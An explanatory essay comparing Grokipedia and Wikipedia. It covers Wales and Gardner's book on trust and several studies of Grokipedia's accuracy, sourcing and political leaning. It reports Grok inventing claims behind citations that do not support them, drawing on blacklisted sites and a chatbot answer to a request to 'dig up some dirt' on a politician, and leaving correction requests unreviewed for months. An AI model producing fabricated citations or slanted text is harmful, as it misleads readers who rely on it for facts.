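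Wikipedia used machine learning long before ChatGPT. Since 2010 a volunteer-run bot called ClueBot NG has used a neural network to spot likely vandalism, which it undoes automatically. In 2015 the Foundation's ORES service began grading the quality of edits.

ClueBot NG shows that editors will let a program act alone when the job is narrow enough. It undoes edits, which restores the previous version without adding new text, and anyone can reverse its decision. A language model that rewrote a sentence to fix a supposed error would add new text, which could contain a new error.

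Some of the latest tools are simpler still, because they don't have to judge whether a sentence is true. On 16 September 2026 the English Wikipedia added a filter that checks edits against fixed conditions to find citations that may have come from AI. Eight days later its editing software began warning people who paste in text that still contains metadata from a major chatbot. The warning reached every other language edition on 8 October.

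## Grokipedia and The Seven Rules of Trust

Jimmy Wales and the Canadian writer Dan Gardner published *The Seven Rules of Trust* on 28 October 2025, the day after Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia. Interviewers on the book tour asked Wales about both, so readers can easily mistake his remarks about Grokipedia for part of the book.

The book is about how organisations and divided societies can build trust, with Wikipedia as the model. Its seven rules are to keep things personal, think well of people, set a clear purpose, trust others, stay civil, remain independent and act transparently. None of them is about AI, which takes up little of the book.

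Wales and Gardner, though, propose on page 190 of the US edition that AI summarise long discussions for editors who join late. A bad summary would be harder to catch than a bad flag from Wales's source-checking tool, because to check it an editor would have to read the whole discussion, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

Independence and transparency are the rules most relevant to AI. An independent organisation doesn't let an owner, advertiser or government decide what it publishes. In an excerpt in *Fortune*, Wales defended Jeff Bezos's decision to call off the *Washington Post*'s endorsement in the 2024 presidential election. The example only partly illustrates independence, because the decision kept the paper from taking a side but Bezos made it as the paper's owner. Transparency means outsiders can see how an organisation makes decisions. Every Wikipedia article has a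 public history of its edits and a talk page where editors argue about them.

Reviewers mostly liked the book but didn't find it very original. The *Financial Times* reviewer thought it read "like a manifesto" and had a "slightly rushed" final section, and the *New Zealand Listener* called its message "common sense". While touring to promote the book, which includes a rule about civility, Wales walked out of a German podcast after 48 seconds when the host pressed him on his claim to be Wikipedia's sole founder.

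### How Grokipedia works

Grok, xAI's language model, writes some Grokipedia entries and adapts others from Wikipedia, sometimes almost word for word. Wikipedia's licence permits this with credit. Musk said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and "add, modify and delete", as PolitiFact reported in November 2025.

Readers can't edit Grokipedia's entries, but they can log in and suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. Grok also makes changes that no reader has requested.

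Grokipedia had 885,279 articles at launch. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*, it had about six million by August 2026, not far short of the English Wikipedia.

As that headline suggests, nobody was maintaining them. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, tested the correction system. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had first sold shares to the public on 12 June, but its Grokipedia article didn't mention the sale. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, they report that other users had suggested the same correction, in some cases the day after the sale, and that all of these requests were still "in review". Updates resumed in September, and version 0.3 came out at the end of the month.

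Grokipedia's daily US visits fell from a peak of more than 460,000 on 28 October 2025 to about 35,000 two weeks later. It may have more influence indirectly. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, report that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its mistakes can reach people who never visit the site. Wilmot (2026), in the *Noema* magazine essay *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, considers the threats to Wikipedia, including AI and authoritarianism, greater than ever.

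### What Wales objects to

Wales's first objection to Grokipedia was about accuracy. In October 2025, before he had looked at the site, he predicted that the language models behind it would make "massive errors". He based this on his general view of hallucination. In February 2026, in New Delhi, he called Grokipedia a "cartoon imitation" of Wikipedia, according to Gizmodo.

In interviews in 2025 and 2026, Wales also complained that Musk has a "thumb on the scales", meaning that the owner can tilt the articles towards his own views. He objected too that readers can't see Grok's training data or the instructions it follows.

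These objections need different evidence, because an encyclopedia could get every date right and still favour one party through its choice of facts, or publish all its instructions and still be full of invented dates.

A Wikimedia Foundation executive told PolitiFact that "even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist". Wikipedia's editors deprecated Grokipedia as a source, partly because an entry adapted from Wikipedia can't independently confirm the claims in Wikipedia's article.

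### Musk's case against Wikipedia

Musk calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia". In a post quoted in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), he argued that because Wikipedia treats "legacy media propaganda" as a valid source, it becomes an extension of that propaganda.

This point is serious because Wikipedia's articles are supposed to represent published views in proportion, but its editors decide which publishers count as reliable. They keep a public list that rates some outlets "generally reliable" and blacklists others. If the approved outlets lean left, an editor could follow every rule and still produce a left-leaning article. Musk's alternative is a model that will "research the rest of the internet" and correct Wikipedia's articles without relying on its list.

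Using more sources doesn't necessarily make a model neutral. Its output still depends on which sources it treats as reliable and on the instructions xAI writes for it.

There is some evidence that Wikipedia has a slant. Vlahos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Wikipedia had a mild to moderate tendency to associate right-of-centre public figures with more negative language. The study doesn't show how much of that language was deserved. Koch and Posztos cite older research in which articles with more revisions showed less bias, which supports Wikipedia's method but suggests that rarely edited articles are more biased.

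Larry Sanger, who launched Wikipedia with Wales, is one of its best-known critics. He wrote "Nine Theses" for reforming Wikipedia and later tried to start a project called "Intellectual Diversity", which aimed to change its rules on representing different viewpoints, religions, parties and nationalities. By July 2026 Wikipedia had banned him. Britta Gustafson, an editor since Wikipedia's first year, argued on Techdirt that he broke the rules on fair discussion by the way he recruited followers to support the proposal, and that the proposal alone was not grounds for a ban. Sanger's supporters could reply that a community that bans its critics will struggle to notice its own bias. Gustafson concedes part of Sanger's case, writing that many of the moderately controversial articles she edits have "glaring gaps" in verifiability and neutrality.

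Wales denies that the left has taken over Wikipedia, but he accepts that some articles are unfair. In November 2025 he called the article "Gaza genocide" "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a very long time". He raised his complaint on the article's talk page, where other editors could dispute it.

### Does Grokipedia make massive errors?

PolitiFact compared a selection of articles in November 2025. It found that many were almost entirely copied from Wikipedia and that the problems were mostly in what Grok had changed:

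- The article on Monday was a 96% match for Wikipedia's but had lost all 22 references.
- The article on the singer Feist had a new line saying that her father died in May 2021. Its citation led to a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie songs, which didn't mention his death and came out while he was alive.
- The article on the military idea of a "culminating point" cited the wrong chapter of Carl von Clausewitz's book.

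PolitiFact itself wrongly said that Grokipedia had misstated the order of the Nobel Prize ceremony, and withdrew the claim in December.

People who have read their own entries report similar problems. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta recalls that her entry falsely accused her Stanford team of censoring 22 million tweets. Adair had two entries, one of which mixed up his career with that of a baseball coach called Bill Adair, but he also thinks Grokipedia can add useful context and balance. Sanger found fabrications in his entry, along with correct information that his Wikipedia article lacked. We can't tell from these cases how common such mistakes are, since people with accurate entries have less reason to write about them.

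*LLMPEDIA* comes closest to measuring Grokipedia's error rate. The paper took 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia subjects that also had Grokipedia entries. A model extracted up to ten claims from each Grokipedia entry and checked them against Wikipedia, then against a list of 133 other websites. The paper applied the same method to articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory.

| Encyclopedia | Checked against | Supported | Contradicted | Not enough evidence |
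|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia | Wikipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| Grokipedia | Other websites | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | Other websites | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |

Even at a contradiction rate of 1.8%, a Grokipedia article with 300 checkable claims would contradict Wikipedia about five times, and these articles averaged more than 7,000 words. They also covered heavily edited subjects, where Wales's argument implies that models will do best.

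The 19.1% is harder to interpret. It includes inventions like the line about Feist's father, but also any true fact that Grok found and Wikipedia lacks, so checking against Wikipedia penalises Grokipedia for doing what Musk promised. The researchers didn't score Wikipedia's own articles against the other websites, so the test can't show which encyclopedia is more accurate. It does support a milder version of Wales's prediction, because Grokipedia contains real errors and did worse on these subjects than a small model working from memory.

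### Copied text and different sources

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the whole site, within three days of its launch. About 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Those articles scored 0.90 for similarity to Wikipedia's, where 1 means the same content, and the rest scored 0.77. Grok had mostly left Wikipedia's short, unfinished articles unchanged, and was much more likely to have rewritten articles that a quality model put in Wikipedia's top grades. Among articles on controversial topics, 93% had no notice.

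The rewritten articles had weaker sources. Among those without the notice, 11.7% cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Across the whole site, Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. It also cited 1,050 shared conversations with Grok. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and Grokipedia's article on him included a claim from the answer.

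Musk could fairly object that Wikipedia's blacklist is itself in dispute, and Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise. But the researchers also used reliability scores that combine several outside ratings. Domains with high scores received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The worst sources received a tiny share of citations in both.

Grokipedia has changed since then, so later data matter. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, revised October 2026) compared nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles as they stood in September 2026. Academic sources made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's. The share of citations to posts, personal blogs and other user-generated material was nearly five times as high in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. The study classified sources by type,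 not quality, and did not check whether they supported the articles.

Grokipedia still gives readers fewer references than Wikipedia for checking what they read, and the gap has barely changed. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 article pairs in November 2025 and found 20.8 references per 1,000 words on Grokipedia and 35.0 on Wikipedia. In September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues found 21.8 and 34.0.

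### Which way does it lean?

Yasseri and Mohammadi also rated the political leaning of the news outlets that each article cited. The sources shifted to the right in articles where Grokipedia departed from Wikipedia's text, though on average they still leaned left. They hardly shifted in articles that stayed close to Wikipedia's text. The shift gives Musk part of what he wanted, but it makes the encyclopedia more neutral only if Wikipedia was too far left to begin with.

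Vlahos and colleagues asked four models, including Grok, to rate articles on 1,394 government members from around the world. The models judged 39% of Grokipedia's articles biased and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia was more favourable to politicians from parties that support gay rights and immigration. Grokipedia favoured the economic right and was more critical of social liberals. A politician's ideology explained 22% of the variation in the ratings of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 6% for Wikipedia's.

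Even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly less neutral than Wikipedia, classifying 66% of Grokipedia's articles as neutral and 70% of Wikipedia's. The researchers based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's, which might have favoured Wikipedia, but removing the definition from a sample of the tests made little difference. Nobody has checked the ratings against human judges, though, and the models varied a lot in how strictly they rated articles.

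Koch and Posztos found a more complicated pattern in biographies of 1,614 US politicians. They used a program that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. About nine in ten Republicans had a Grokipedia biography that read as more conservative than their Wikipedia one, while Democrats' biographies split almost evenly. The researchers then compared the biographies of 1,022 of the politicians with their voting records in Congress. On both sites, politicians who voted more conservatively had biographies that read as more conservative, but the increase was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's biographies read as further right for the most conservative politicians and further left for the most liberal.

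Their example is Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, who in 2019 signed a law restricting abortion. Wikipedia reports that he signed it. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". Both sentences can be accurate, so fact-checking wouldn't reveal the difference. But the program can't always distinguish sharing a view from describing it, so some of the slant it measures may be description.

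To test whether Grokipedia favoured candidates Musk backed, the same study compared the biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with those of 31 in similarly contested races where it hadn't. It found no clear difference in slant. This is evidence against favouritism towards those candidates, but not against a general tilt towards Musk's opinions. NBC News noticed, for example, that Musk's own entry left out the gesture he made in January 2025 that many people compared to a Nazi salute.

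### Would more transparency help?

If xAI published Grok's instructions, it would partly answer Wales's complaint about secrecy and help test his suspicion of Musk. Researchers can already measure Grokipedia's slant from its articles, but they can't explain it. Yasseri and Mohammadi think Grokipedia's creators might have shifted its sources deliberately. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Finding an instruction to distrust the mainstream press would support Yasseri and Mohammadi's explanation.

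Publishing the training data would probably help less. No reader could get through it all, and a list of documents wouldn't show how much each one influences the model.

Publishing Grok's instructions wouldn't solve the accuracy problem. Anyone could already click the citation for the false claim about Feist's father and see that it led to a list of songs. The claim was there because nobody had checked it before publication. Readers also need a way to get mistakes fixed. In the summer of 2026 several people knew what was missing from the SpaceX article, but none of them could add it. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* quotes a call for "transparency, oversight, and regulation", which implies that disclosure alone isn't enough.

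Transparency isn't enough for Wikipedia either. The full history of its "Gaza genocide" article was public, and Wales still thought the result was terrible. But he could see how it had come about and argue for changes with people who had the power to make them.
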